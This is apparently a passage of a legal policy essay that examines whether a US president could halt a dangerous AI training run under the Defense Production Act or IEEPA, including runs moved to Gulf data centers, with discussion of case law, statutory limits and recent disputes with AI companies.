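The Supreme Court came close to this question in L. P. Steuart & Bro. v. Bowles (1944). The government had cut off a Washington fuel-oil dealer for a year for breaking wartime rationing rules. The dealer argued that Congress had never authorized this punishment. The Court upheld the order, and Justice Douglas reasoned that a power to allocate scarce oil includes the power to keep it from dealers who would waste or divert it. But he added that the case would be quite different if the government's reasons had nothing to do with distributing oil.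 A company could quote that passage against an order halting AI training, because the danger of a new AI model has nothing to do with distributing computing power.

The regulations contain a similar limit. The Commerce Department's policy is to use allocation only when supply is too short to meet defense needs through rated orders, or when relying on rated orders would badly disrupt the economy. Baker notes that the president's directions take precedence over an agency's, so the president could get around this limit by signing the order himself. The limit would still help the company in court as evidence of how the government has long understood the power's purpose.

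Title VII of the same Act also counts against the government. It lets the president "suspend or prohibit" a foreign takeover of an American company if the takeover threatens national security. A company would argue that Congress wrote an explicit power to prohibit there but not in Title I. The argument is decent but not decisive, because Congress added the takeover provision in 1988, long after it wrote Title I's allocation power. The major questions doctrine would give judges a further reason to side with the company.

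### Gold mines and racetracks

The government has used this method once to shut down a lawful industry. In October 1942 the War Production Board issued Limitation Order L-208 against gold mines it considered nonessential. The order gave operators a short time to stop breaking new ore and then allowed only the work needed to keep the mines safe and in repair. Mining equipment and skilled miners were scarce, especially in copper, and the Board hoped the gold miners would move to copper mines. It revoked the order in 1945.

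Several mining companies sued for compensation and lost in the Supreme Court in United States v. Central Eureka Mining Co. (1958). The government had never occupied the mines or used their equipment, and the majority treated the closure as a wartime regulation whose costs the owners had to bear. Justice Harlan dissented. He regarded L-208 as the only order of the war that expressly required a productive industry to shut down, and he thought the government had in effect taken the mines to get their workers.

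L-208 rested on a law that the Second War Powers Act of 1942 had amended, because Congress did not pass the DPA until 1950. The wording of the two allocation powers is very similar, though. The wartime law also let the president allocate materials and facilities "in such manner, upon such conditions and to such extent" as he thought necessary, and Congress presumably knew when it passed the DPA how the Board had used those words. A government lawyer defending a halt order would probably make this argument first.

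The comparison has two weaknesses. First, the wartime law applied when defense needs would cause a shortage, and the Board closed the gold mines to free resources for copper mines. An order halting AI training because it is dangerous would not be meant to relieve a shortage. Second, Central Eureka was a dispute over money. The companies wanted payment for an order that had ended thirteen years before the decision, and the case is stronger authority that the government need not pay than that the word "allocate" covers any closure a president wants.

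During the Korean War, the government used the DPA itself to ration aluminum, copper and other materials between military and civilian producers, as Rozenshtein mentions. It limited how much metal civilian manufacturers could use and barred copper from a list of less essential products. In October 1950 it also stopped builders from starting new projects for amusement and recreation, such as racetracks and bowling alleys. That is probably the closest thing to a halt order in the DPA's history, since officials forbade a whole class of work without taking over any site. But their reason was again to save materials, in this case steel and other construction materials, for other users.

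### The limit on controlling civilian markets

Congress then narrowed these powers. It added section 4511(b) in 1952, and in 1953 it rewrote the section to end most government control over civilian markets while keeping the powers for defense production. The Korean War orders on copper and racetracks came before the 1953 rewrite, so they are weaker evidence of what a president can do today.

Under section 4511(b), the president may not use these powers to control "the general distribution of any material in the civilian market" unless he finds both that the material is scarce, critical and essential to national defense, and that defense needs for it cannot otherwise be met without disrupting the civilian market badly enough to cause real hardship. In March 2020 President Trump made these findings for ventilators and protective equipment.

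Title I requires the findings only for controlling the general distribution of a material, though the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) describes them as a condition for any use of Title I. The Pentagon does not make such findings for each of its 300,000 rated orders.

An order that stopped one company's run on one cluster would probably fall outside the limit in section 4511(b), because it would control only what that company does with chips it already has. The government could also argue that computing capacity is a service or a facility. When Congress added "services" to the allocation power in 1991, it didn't add the word to section 4511(b). A rule that barred every AI developer from using advanced chips for training would be harder to defend, because it would look much more like control of the market for chips. The president would then have to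 show that the chips were scarce and that defense needed them. A finding that the resulting models were dangerous wouldn't satisfy either condition.

### Why the president can't simply take the data center

Under the Supreme Court's decision in Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer (1952), a president who found this route too uncertain could not take over the data center instead, at least where no statute allows it. In April 1952, during the Korean War and hours before a steel strike, President Truman ordered his secretary of commerce to seize most of the country's steel mills and keep them running. The companies sued, and the Court held 6–3 that Truman had no power to do so.

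Justice Black, writing for the Court, reasoned that a president's power to issue such an order has to come from an act of Congress or from the Constitution. Truman's lawyers didn't rely on any statute. They argued that his constitutional duties, including his role as commander in chief, together gave him enough authority. Black thought the decision to take private property to keep production going belonged to Congress, even in wartime.

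The DPA was part of the argument over Truman's seizure of the steel mills in 1952. Title II of the act then let the government requisition property if it followed certain procedures, but the administration considered them too slow for the emergency. The requisition power lapsed in the 1950s, and Congress formally repealed Title II in 2009. A president who seized a data center today under the DPA would have less statutory support than Truman could have had.

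Youngstown applies to more than physical seizure. If the president ordered the Delaware company to stop training and cited only his duty to protect the country, he would still be making a rule for private industry without Congress. Justice Jackson's concurrence, which later courts have relied on more than Black's opinion, adds that a president's power is weakest when he acts against the will of Congress. Congress limited civilian controls in 1953 and repealed the power to requisition, and a company could cite both as some evidence of that will. The government's lawyers would therefore have to show that "allocate" covers the order, and if they failed, they could not rely on the emergency itself.

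### What a company risks by refusing

Section 4513 makes it a crime to willfully disobey an order under Title I, punishable by a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both. The general federal sentencing law allows larger fines, up to $200,000 for a company or twice what it gained from the offense. A company in the middle of a training run that costs hundreds of millions of dollars might accept even that, though its executives would probably care more about prison.

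The government can also ask a federal court to enforce the Act by injunction, which is quicker than a criminal trial. A company that ignored the injunction would be in contempt, and a judge could impose daily fines large enough to press it to comply. Rozenshtein expects a company that receives a DPA order it considers unlawful to comply under protest and immediately seek a temporary restraining order, which a court can sometimes grant within days. Complying with a halt order, even under protest, gives the government what it wanted, though the company can resume training from the saved weights if it wins.

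Baker lists the arguments he expects in litigation over AI. Companies might claim that the order has too little to do with national defense, that officials ignored the Act's requirements, that the order violates the First, Fourth or Fifth Amendment, or that the allocation power has lapsed through disuse. The disuse argument is weak, because American courts hardly ever treat an unused federal statute as no longer in force. Central Eureka is an obstacle to the Fifth Amendment claim for compensation, although courts have since become somewhat readier to treat a regulation as a taking of property. The First Amendment claim is harder to predict. Rozenshtein considers it unsettled whether forcing a company to retrain a model compels it to express values it rejects. If training is a form of expression, an order not to train would raise a similar problem.

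Cloud companies have less reason than AI developers to fight a DPA order. Section 707 of the Act protects anyone who follows such an order from liability for damages, even if a court later finds the order invalid. A cloud company that shut down a customer's training run under an order would therefore have a good defense if the customer sued for breach of contract. Baker thinks the protection doesn't extend to torts, meaning civil wrongs other than breach of contract, but a cloud company's main worry is the lease. The government may therefore find it easier to stop a training run through the owner of the chips than through the developer of the model.

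### How officials have used the Act on AI companies

President Biden's Executive Order 14110, signed in October 2023, used the DPA to require developers of the most powerful models to report their training activities, their safety test results and how they protected the weights. It relied on Title VII, which lets the government collect information from industry, including by subpoena. The order did not let officials stop a run. Even so, Republicans called it overreach, and Trump revoked it on his first day back in office in January 2025. A future president could use Title VII the same way to help detect a dangerous run.

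Title VII also allows companies to make voluntary agreements with government approval and protection from antitrust law. The Federal Emergency Management Agency used this provision in August 2020 to let makers of medical supplies coordinate during the pandemic. A joint pause by AI developers would fit the provision awkwardly, because the provision is meant for preparedness programs and for expanding production and supply. The government also could not use it to order a halt, since companies are free to reject an agreement.

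The second Trump administration has threatened to use the compulsory powers. Anthropic's contract barred the military from using its Claude models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and gave the company until that Friday to accept terms without those restrictions. Hegseth threatened to invoke the DPA if the company refused.

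Rozenshtein distinguishes two demands the Pentagon might have made. If it only wanted to use the existing model without the contractual restrictions, it had a respectable argument under the allocation power, because it could say it was changing the conditions of an existing service. If it wanted Anthropic to retrain Claude without its safety training, it would be demanding something close to a new product. He also notes that Hegseth contradicted himself by calling Anthropic a supply chain risk while threatening to use a law that depends on its technology being essential.

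Anthropic did not give in, and the government did not invoke the DPA, so the episode produced no ruling on how far Title I extends to AI. Instead, Trump told federal agencies to stop using the company's products, the Pentagon designated it a supply-chain risk, and Anthropic sued. When officials wanted Anthropic to switch off two models in June, they appear to have used export controls rather than the DPA, which is weak evidence that government lawyers don't see the DPA as the natural tool for stopping an activity.

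Pentagon leaders reportedly considered using the Defense Production Act to pressure Nvidia into reinstating its chief executive, though the report is disputed. The Act doesn't let a president choose who runs a company. But an administration official told the Washington Post that the government could use it to make Nvidia shift production to less profitable military projects, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pete Hegseth, officials weighed using emergency law to reinstate Nvidia's Huang*.

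If that account is right, the officials understood that a company may give way on an unrelated point to avoid the damage that lawful orders under the Act can do to its other business. An administration that wanted to stop a training run could threaten to fill the developer's clusters with military work until the developer agreed. Baker makes a milder version of this point when he writes that the mere availability of a power is sometimes enough leverage. The threat would be vulnerable in court if the company could prove the motive, but no court would review it if the company gave in first.

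### A power close to its expiry date

Title I expires unless Congress keeps renewing it. It was due to lapse on September 30, 2026, but a stopgap spending bill extended it to December 11, 2026, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026), which is part of the bill's text. The trade association ASA's *Congress Advances Stopgap Funding Bill Through December 11* also lists the DPA among the laws the bill extended. Trump signed the bill on September 2, according to IBTimes UK's *Congress Faces Dec 11 Shutdown Deadline*.

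By December 3 Congress had not passed another extension. That day the Senate majority leader, John Thune, took a procedural step toward a package that would combine a new stopgap with the annual defense policy bill and other measures (Rosenberg and Rainey, *Lawmakers Eye Year-End Megabill to Avert Shutdown, Fund Military*, 2026). Negotiators were still arguing over money for the war with Iran. The White House budget office had sent Congress a request that assumed a stopgap lasting until March 31, 2027, according to the law firm Akin's *Stuffed Agenda, Unfinished Approps* (2026). A new stopgap would probably renew the DPA, as the last one did, but that won't be certain until the text is law.

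If Congress missed the date, the president could not issue a new halt order under section 4511(a) until Congress revived the power. Under a 1975 law, another Title I power, in section 4511(c), continues even if the rest of the Act expires. It lets the president allocate materials to maximize domestic energy supplies, but it would be a poor basis for a halt order because the president would have to show that the allocation served energy production or conservation.

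The House also has a longer-term bill, H.R. 7688, which would extend the Act to September 30, 2031, and narrow Title I. The president can now use Title I whenever he thinks it necessary or appropriate for national defense. Under the bill, according to the Congressional Research Service, he could use Title I only to address a national emergency he has declared, a natural disaster declared under the main federal disaster law, or a public health emergency. The House Financial Services Committee approved the bill 41–0 in April 2026, but by mid-August nobody had introduced a companion bill in the Senate.

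Requiring a declared national emergency would add a step to issuing a halt order but would not prevent one. A president can declare an emergency with a signature, and many such declarations are in force at any time. But he would have to name the emergency and connect the order to it, which would give a company something specific to challenge in court. If he ignored the new conditions, his order would be in the position Jackson thought weakest, because he would be exceeding limits Congress had set on the power.

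## Does the Defense Production Act apply outside the United States?

The DPA almost certainly gives a president no power to stop work at a foreign site. Under section 713, headed "Territorial application of chapter" in the U.S. Code (50 U.S.C. § 4562), the Act's provisions "shall be applicable to the United States, its Territories and possessions", and the District of Columbia. If the Delaware company moved its training run from Texas back to the Gulf, the government would have to overcome this provision even if a court accepted the broadest view of the allocation power. The Code's notes record no amendment to the provision since September 1950.

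### A limit, or a clause about Hawaii

Section 713 most naturally reads as a limit on where the Act applies, because Congress listed the places covered and a list normally excludes what it leaves out.

Government lawyers could answer that the sentence in section 713 doesn't contain the word "only" and that Congress wrote it to cover the territories, which in 1950 included Alaska and Hawaii, without addressing foreign countries. The table of contents of Congress' *The Defense Production Act of 1950* (1950) lists titles on prices, wages and consumer credit, which Congress later ended. Congress presumably wanted those controls to cover a shop in Honolulu as well as one in Chicago. The Emergency Price Control Act of 1942 had a clause in the same words, so the drafters may have copied it.

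This may well be the better explanation of why Congress wrote the sentence, but it doesn't help the government much. If section 713 doesn't address foreign countries, courts will apply the presumption against extraterritoriality, and the rest of Title I gives them no clear reason to set it aside. The Supreme Court had decided Foley Bros. the year before, so Congress had recent notice that a law that doesn't mention foreign countries would not apply abroad. The Act's definition of "person" doesn't mention nationality, so applying the Act abroad would raise the same problem as in Foley Bros., where the law would also have covered an Iranian working beside Filardo.

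The choice of reading mainly affects whether the government can still use Bowman to argue that the Act applies abroad. It can if the sentence only guarantees coverage of the territories, but if the sentence limits where the Act applies, Congress has already rejected that argument.

Other parts of the Act mostly support the domestic view. Section 706 lets prosecutors bring a criminal case in any federal district where part of the violation occurred, but it has no rule for violations that happen entirely abroad, which suggests Congress had domestic violations in mind. In Aramco, Chief Justice Rehnquist drew a similar inference from the venue rules of Title VII of the Civil Rights Act. This is weak evidence on its own, because a general federal statute provides a venue for crimes committed abroad. The government could point to the Act's finding that the country must respond to "actions taken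 outside of the United States" that could reduce supplies of strategic materials. But that finding is about shortages, which the president can address with orders to companies at home.

Given the Supreme Court's decision on the leased base in Bermuda, courts might read "possessions" slightly more broadly, so that the Act covers a cluster on a foreign military base that the United States holds on similar terms.

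### Canada, Australia and Britain

Title III, which lets the government expand production with loans, loan guarantees and purchases, does cover some foreign companies. CBS News' *Trump to use the Defense Production Act to boost U.S. gas* describes a typical use, an October 2026 plan to spend $150 million on fuel refining. The Act gives preference to "domestic sources", which include companies that do substantially all of the work in Canada. In December 2023 Congress added Australia and the United Kingdom for Title III, but the government may use companies there only for defense needs that American and Canadian companies can't fully meet, and it has to report to Congress 30 days before acting.

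So section 713 can't mean that the Act has no effect beyond American territory. But Title III sends money abroad, which a Canadian mining company is free to refuse. A company fighting a halt order would also point out how cautious Congress was with two of the country's closest allies. It is hard to believe that the same Congress thought the president could already give compulsory orders to a data center's operator in Abu Dhabi.

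The Act's definition of "national defense" includes military and critical infrastructure assistance to "any foreign nation". That widens the purposes of an order without changing where the order applies. The president can require an American factory to make shells for an ally before doing its commercial work, but the definition gives him no power over a factory in the ally's country.

### What the Commerce Department tells companies

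The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs the main system of rated orders, the Defense Priorities and Allocations System. Its guide for companies, *Defense Priorities and Allocations System (DPAS)* (2024), says the rules bind every entity physically located in the United States, whoever owns it. The guide describes the rules as "not extraterritorial" and says they don't bind foreign companies abroad or the foreign subsidiaries of American companies. An Emirati company with an office in California would therefore have to accept a rated order there, but an American company's subsidiary in Abu Dhabi would not have to accept one.

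The guide also covers a case similar to the subsidiary site, in which an American company has accepted a rated order and needs parts from its own subsidiary abroad. A company must normally pass the rating on to its suppliers, but the rating does not apply abroad. If the subsidiary puts the order first anyway, BIS calls that "a business decision, not a requirement". The subsidiary also doesn't get the protection against lawsuits in section 707 of the Act. If the Gulf subsidiary shut down a cluster at the US government's request and broke its contracts with local customers, it would have to defend itself in local courts without that protection.

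The department's regulations support the guide. Under the current text, in eCFR's *Special Priorities Assistance*, priority ratings "have no legal authority outside of the United States", and the 2003 edition of the Code of Federal Regulations has the same words. Since the Supreme Court decided Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo in 2024, judges no longer have to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute, but they still give weight to a reading the agency has held for a long time. A president could order the department to rewrite the regulation, but his lawyers would then have to explain why the department's reading had been wrong for more than twenty years.

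The guide doesn't discuss branch sites. The Delaware company is physically in the United States, so the rules bind it, and a branch is legally part of the same company. If the Pentagon placed a rated order with it for computing capacity and its American clusters were full, the company might have to move other customers' work or use its chips in the Gulf. Using the Gulf chips could take capacity from the training run there, though if the company were determined to finish the run, it could fill the order from Texas.

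### Requests to allies

The United States has an alternative way to get defense supplies from abroad, but it depends on consent. Under bilateral security of supply arrangements, the Department of War (the Defense Department's current name for itself) may "request priority delivery" from companies in a partner country. Some partner governments have set up voluntary codes of conduct, whose members promise to make every reasonable effort to help. If a company hasn't joined, American officials ask the partner country's defense ministry to make the request.

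The Congressional Research Service's *Security of Supply Arrangements (SOSAs)* (2021) describes the arrangements as non-binding and states that neither the Defense Production Act nor the priorities rules have legal authority outside the United States. It also raises the possibility that a foreign company could benefit from preferred access to American suppliers and later fail to fill American requests. It suggests a mild remedy for this, which is to suspend the arrangement temporarily.

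The partners get a firmer commitment in return. With the Commerce Department's authorization, a foreign government or company can place a rated order that an American supplier has to accept. The Department of Defense described its arrangement with Estonia in similarly unequal terms. Estonia gets assurances under the American priorities system, while Estonian firms "voluntarily agree" to do what they can. If the DPA already bound companies abroad, or even only the subsidiaries of American companies, the Pentagon would have much less reason to negotiate for voluntary help.

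The list of partners has grown from eight in 2021 to eighteen, plus Canada, which has a separate memorandum with the Commerce Department. No Gulf state is on the list. Even if the Emirates joined, the arrangements would not cover a request to stop work, because they are for delivering goods and services sooner.

### An order served in California

The government's best reply is that officials could serve the order on the Delaware company at its California headquarters, without sending anything to Abu Dhabi. If the company refused, section 706 would let them sue wherever it "resides or transacts business". The company could also carry out the order from California. American courts sometimes order people before them to stop doing things in other countries, as they did with Steele's watch sales in Mexico.

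An American head office gives a court power over the company, but that doesn't establish that the president has power under the statute to allocate a data hall in the Gulf. If serving an order on the head office were enough, section 713 would restrict very little, because nearly every foreign plant that an American company owns takes instructions from an American office. The labor board's order against Asplundh, also an American company, failed because the dismissals had taken place in Ottawa.

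A narrower order would have a better chance. The Act defines "services" to include any effort needed for the development or use of an industrial resource or a critical technology item, so the president could try to allocate work done in the United States to support the run. He could divert American servers that store the run's code, or replacement chips still in an American warehouse, to other uses. Section 713 would not block such an order on either reading, but the doubts about using allocation to stop work would remain.

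The California engineers are a harder case because Congress excluded "contracts of employment" from the priorities power. The allocation clause has no such exclusion, but a judge would probably be wary of letting the president use it to control the engineers' work by calling that work a service. An order limited to servers and spare parts would make the training run more difficult without ending it, since the team in the data hall could copy the code in advance.

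### Demanding information about a foreign run

Section 713 matters much less if the president only wants information. Section 705, in Title VII of the DPA, lets him require reports, records and sworn testimony from "any person" as necessary to enforce or administer the Act, which includes studying what American industry can do for national defense. If the Delaware company can open the Gulf run's logs in California, it can also hand them over there. A court would probably regard that as a domestic application, because the conduct section 705 regulates is giving the government information.

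Courts have gone quite far in requiring companies to produce records held abroad. In 1983 a federal appeals court upheld fines of $50,000 a day against Marc Rich & Co., a Swiss commodities trader that had refused to give an American grand jury documents held in Switzerland. That case involved a criminal investigation, and the court found that the company had enough connection to the United States. A company incorporated in Delaware could hardly deny such a connection.

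The Commerce Department seems to have shared this view of section 705. In September 2024 it proposed a rule to implement the reporting requirements in President Biden's executive order on AI. Companies would have had to report every quarter on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and on very large computing clusters. The rule would have covered companies organized under American law, including their foreign branches. The department never finalized the rule, so no court considered whether section 705 covers foreign branches.

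Regulations under Section 705 must ensure that officials define an inquiry's purpose in advance and that no other federal agency already has adequate data. A company might object that a run in Abu Dhabi isn't part of the "United States industrial base", though the government could answer that it is studying the company's abilities, wherever the company uses them. Section 705 also mentions inspecting "premises or property", but inspections in the Gulf would need the host state's permission.

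The foreign owner of a site is also much harder to question than its American customer. In 1984 another appeals court ruled against the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which had served a subpoena on Naji Nahas, a Brazilian investor, in São Paulo. The commission's statute let it require evidence from any place in the United States, and the court refused to extend that power to a foreign citizen in his own country. A Gulf landlord with no American office could make the same argument under section 713.

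If Congress let the Act lapse, the president could no longer give orders under it but could keep demanding information for two years. Willfully refusing such a demand carries the same criminal penalty as disobeying a Title I order.

### The same run at four sites

The government has its best case for a halt order at the branch site, but it would still probably lose. The Delaware company that receives the order owns the chips and runs the data hall, so the order binds the right company, and the only objection is that the facility is in the Gulf. The government could easily get information about the site, because the same company owns all the records.

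The government has a weaker case at the subsidiary's site, because BIS has explicitly told companies that such a subsidiary isn't subject to the rules. The Delaware company could still have to report on the run. It owns the whole subsidiary and can replace the board, so it would have trouble convincing a judge that it couldn't get the logs. Whether the government could also make it use that control to stop the run is a separate question that also arises under other laws.

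At the joint-venture site, the Delaware company can't make the "business decision" that BIS leaves to companies, because the host state's fund has 60 percent of the votes. The government could demand any records the Delaware company holds or has a contractual right to obtain, but there might be few of these if the joint company runs the training itself and shares only summaries with its shareholders.

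The president's power to allocate resources and the government's power to demand information differ most at a leased site. The president can't allocate the building, because the landlord is a foreign company on foreign soil. But the American tenant trains the model, so it has the code, the logs and usually the latest weights, and officials could learn almost as much about the run as they could at a branch site. They couldn't use the Act to stop the rent payments, because Title I covers materials, services and facilities, and a payment to a landlord in Abu Dhabi is none of these.

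## What could IEEPA, the emergency economic powers law, prohibit at a foreign site?

Under IEEPA, the president could stop an American company's rent payments to the foreign owner of a data center. The law expressly lets him "prohibit" dealings with foreign countries and their nationals, so it suits a halt order much better than the Defense Production Act does. He could probably forbid the company to train a model on the foreign landlord's chips, or to buy electricity for the run from the host state's utility. The main problems for government lawyers would be showing that the threat comes from abroad even though the developer is American, and avoiding an exemption that protects the exchange of information across borders.

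### Five conditions

IEEPA grew out of the Trading with the Enemy Act of 1917, a wartime law that Congress extended in the 1930s to peacetime emergencies and to domestic as well as international transactions (Casey, Rennack and Elsea 2024, *The International Emergency Economic Powers Act*). In the 1970s, congressional committees found that the country had been in a continuous state of emergency for more than forty years. Congress responded with the National Emergencies Act in 1976 and IEEPA in 1977, both meant to limit the president's emergency powers.

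The limits appear in two sections of the U.S. Code, 1701 and 1702. Together they set five conditions for an order:

- The president has declared a national emergency over the threat.
- The threat is "unusual and extraordinary" and has its source "in whole or substantial part outside the United States".
- The order concerns property in which a foreign country or foreign national has "any interest".
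- The person who receives the order, or the property, is subject to US jurisdiction.
- The order uses one of the listed powers, such as to "direct and compel", "prevent" or "prohibit", and no exemption applies.

The first condition is easy to meet. By January 2024 presidents had declared 69 emergencies under IEEPA, and 39 were still in force, the oldest dating from the Iranian hostage crisis of 1979. An emergency ends after a year unless the president continues it, as the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Economic Sanctions* explains. Congress can end one earlier by joint resolution, which the president can veto. The president must consult Congress "in every possible instance" before using the powers and report to it immediately afterwards.

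Section 1701 requires the president to declare a new emergency for each new threat, so an emergency declared over Chinese technology would not support an order against a dangerous American model.

### A threat from outside the United States

The Delaware company would argue that any danger has its source in the United States, because engineers in California designed the model, executives there approved the run, and the same run would be just as dangerous in Texas. But section 1701 doesn't mention the nationality of whoever creates a threat, and it requires only a "substantial part" of the threat's source to be abroad. Government lawyers could argue that a model in Abu Dhabi, on machines that foreign technicians maintain, meets that standard.

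The government would probably prefer a finding about foreign actors. The president might find that a hostile intelligence service could steal the weights from the site, or that the host state could keep the latest copy of the model and finish training it. A judge would find either easier to accept than a claim that an American company is a foreign threat.

But the company could respond to such a finding by offering to move the run to Texas. If the president agreed, his order would only have moved the run, not ended it. If he stopped the run in Texas too, he would undermine his claim that the threat came from abroad, and under section 1701 the powers "may not be exercised for any other purpose". IEEPA is therefore a better basis for moving a training run to the United States than for ending it, and the president's case would be weakest if he thought the model itself was too dangerous to exist.

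How closely a court would examine the finding is uncertain. Judges have usually refused to reconsider a president's view that an emergency exists, as a federal court in Massachusetts did in 1986 when importers challenged President Reagan's embargo on Nicaragua. They have been more willing to ask whether an order has anything to do with the threat. In 2025 the Court of International Trade struck down President Trump's tariffs imposed over drug trafficking because taxing lawful imports did not "deal with" the drug trade. A halt order would pass that test easily, since stopping the training run deals directly with the danger. If the evidence is classified, the government may show it to the judge but not the company.

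### Foreign property at the four sites

An American company can train a model in Texas on its own chips without using any foreign property. At a foreign site, some foreign property interest is almost unavoidable, so moving a training run abroad may make it easier for the president to stop.

| Arrangement | Property with a foreign interest | What the president could forbid the Delaware company to do |
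|---|---|---|
| Branch site | Any land leased from a local owner, and the contracts for power and network service | Pay for the land or buy the power |
| Subsidiary site | Everything the subsidiary owns | Send the subsidiary money, code, staff or instructions for the run |
| Joint-venture site | Everything the joint company owns | Supply staff and code, or use the joint company's chips |
| Leased site | The building, the chips and the lease itself | Use the chips, pay the rent or renew the lease |

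Courts have read the phrase "any interest" broadly. In 2001 the Treasury froze the assets of the Global Relief Foundation, a charity it suspected of supporting terrorism. The charity argued that it was an Illinois corporation and that no foreigner owned its property. A federal appeals court ruled against it in 2002, reasoning that an interest in property can mean benefiting from it as well as holding legal title.

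At the subsidiary site, the foreign property interest comes from the subsidiary's incorporation abroad, because OFAC ordinarily treats a company organized under foreign law as a foreign national, even if Americans own all of it. The separate incorporation that keeps the subsidiary outside the DPA therefore helps the government under IEEPA, at least for orders to the parent. The Delaware parent might object that Congress wasn't thinking of an American company's dealings with its own subsidiary. But President Johnson set a contrary precedent in 1968, when he used the Trading with the Enemy Act, which has the same words about foreign property, to limit how much American companies could invest in their foreign affiliates.

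The branch site is the hardest of the four for the government because the Delaware company owns the chips. The company may be right to argue that a foreign interest in the electricity contract gives the president no power over the computing, but he could still stop the computing if he could forbid the company to buy the electricity. The company could avoid this only by generating its own power on land it owned outright, which is unlikely in a Gulf state.

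A training run in Texas can also involve foreign property, for example if an Emirati company owns the data center. Domestic and foreign sites therefore differ in degree, and lawyers looking for a foreign interest in a large American AI project would often find one.

### Whom the order binds, and for what conduct

US jurisdiction covers the Delaware company and its American engineers but generally not the Gulf landlord. Whether an order could directly bind a locally incorporated subsidiary depends on ownership rules, which vary by sanctions program.

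The order would also have to cover what the Delaware company does in the Gulf. IEEPA has no clause applying it "anywhere in the world", so the company could invoke the presumption against extraterritoriality. The government would answer that the law expressly covers foreign exchange, exports and dealings in foreign property, and would accomplish little if it applied only inside the United States. This is a good argument, and practice supports it, because sanctions rules have always covered the foreign branches of American companies.

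Regan v. Wald (1984) also helps the government. In 1982 the Reagan administration stopped most Americans from paying for ordinary travel in Cuba, and several people who wanted to go sued. The Supreme Court upheld the restriction 5–4. The government relied on the Trading with the Enemy Act, because Congress had let existing embargoes continue under that law when it passed IEEPA, but the key phrase about foreign property is the same in both laws. Much of the spending would have taken place in Cuban hotels and restaurants. The justices didn't discuss the presumption, so the case shows only that they saw no difficulty in regulating Americans' purchases abroad.

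In 1994 Congress removed the president's power under IEEPA to block transactions "ordinarily incident to travel", including living expenses in a foreign country. To stop American engineers from working at a data center in Abu Dhabi, the president would therefore have to prohibit the work itself, because he couldn't prohibit them from paying rent there.

If a judge did apply the presumption, the government could limit the order to acts in the United States, such as rent payments from an American bank account and the California engineers' work on the training run.

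### What the president could order

The U.S. Code's *Presidential authorities*, section 1702, lists the dealings that a president may control, including the "use" of foreign property and "exercising any right, power, or privilege" over it. An order that forbids the Delaware company to use a landlord's chips for training fits these words closely, without stretching a word such as "allocate".

The president may also act through licenses. He could forbid all American companies from training models above a certain size on foreign-owned chips, then have OFAC or the Commerce Department license the runs that officials consider safe. OFAC runs most sanctions programs this way. A separate clause covers bank transfers in which a foreign national has an interest, so he could block a company's rent payments even if it kept using the chips.

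The words "direct and compel" could support an order to do something. The main case on them is Dames & Moore v. Regan (1981). Dames & Moore, an American engineering company, was suing Iran's atomic energy agency for about $3.4 million, and a court had attached Iranian bank assets to secure the claim. After the United States and Iran agreed to end the hostage crisis in January 1981, the president canceled such attachments, ordered banks to transfer Iranian assets, and suspended claims like this one so that an international tribunal could hear them. The Supreme Court held that IEEPA authorized canceling the attachments and ordering the transfers. It found no authority in IEEPA for suspending the claims, but upheld the suspension on other grounds.

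By analogy with Dames & Moore, the president might compel the Delaware company to shut down the job properly and delete the weights from the landlord's machines before its engineers log out, which would help keep the landlord from finishing the run with a saved copy. The analogy is imperfect because Iran owned the assets in that case, while an American company owns the weights. The government would have to rely on the landlord's interest in the disks that hold them.

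IEEPA also lets the president demand records and sworn reports about any transaction he may regulate, so he could require the company to hand over logs of the training run. Anyone who follows an order under the law in good faith has a defense to lawsuits in American courts. The company could use that defense if the landlord sued in New York for unpaid rent, but a court in Abu Dhabi wouldn't have to recognize it.

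The president couldn't use IEEPA to confiscate the site. Since 2001 the law has let him confiscate foreign property during armed hostilities or after an attack, but only if the owner planned or aided the hostilities or attack and the property is under US jurisdiction. An Emirati landlord's building meets neither condition.

### After the tariff case

The Supreme Court gave its fullest recent reading of IEEPA's powers in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026), in which six justices held that the law does not authorize tariffs. Trump had used it in 2025 to impose tariffs on almost every country, starting at 10 percent and reaching 145 percent on most Chinese goods.

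Chief Justice Roberts wrote for all six justices in the majority on what the text means. The government relied on the power to "regulate … importation", and Roberts replied that no other statute uses "regulate" to include taxing. He said the listed powers cover "sanctioning foreign actors or controlling domestic actors engaged in foreign commerce", for example by blocking imports or prohibiting transactions. An American company that rents chips in Abu Dhabi is a domestic actor engaged in foreign commerce, so this passage helps the government. Roberts also called tariffs "different in kind, not degree" from compelling or prohibiting something, because tariffs raise revenue, which a halt order would not do.

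The majority opinion doesn't settle the matter, because Roberts declined to define the outer limits of the power to regulate imports. But the opinion makes it hard to argue that the case weakened IEEPA's power to prohibit. Justice Gorsuch noted in a separate opinion that the president can do more than tax imports, since he can void or prevent them.

Only Justices Gorsuch and Barrett joined the part of Roberts's opinion that applied the major questions doctrine. Under this doctrine, courts expect Congress to speak clearly when it gives the executive a power of great economic or political importance. The Court had used it in 2023 to stop President Biden from canceling $430 billion in student debt. Roberts rejected the government's proposed exception for emergencies and foreign affairs, writing that "there is no major questions exception to the major questions doctrine". He stressed that no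 president had used IEEPA for tariffs in the law's almost fifty years and that the government itself valued the resulting trade deals at up to $15 trillion.

A company resisting a halt order would adapt these points, noting that no president has used IEEPA to stop an American company from developing its own product because the product was dangerous, and that AI is a large part of the economy. But this argument is weaker than it was against tariffs. Presidents have banned transactions under IEEPA for decades, and the statute includes the word "prohibit". Roberts also relied heavily on Congress's exclusive power to tax, and he left open how the major questions doctrine applies to other powers that affect foreign affairs. The argument would be much stronger against a ban on all large training runs by American companies abroad than against an order halting one run, which is a modest use of power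 next to worldwide tariffs.

The company would also have trouble finding five votes for a major questions argument. Justices Kagan, Sotomayor and Jackson rejected the tariffs on ordinary statutory interpretation and saw no need for the doctrine. Gorsuch complained that they had read other broad statutes generously, including one they thought allowed a vaccine mandate for 84 million workers. Thomas, Alito and Kavanaugh dissented and would have upheld the tariffs. Some of these six justices might still vote against a halt order, but probably because of the foreign-threat condition or an exemption.

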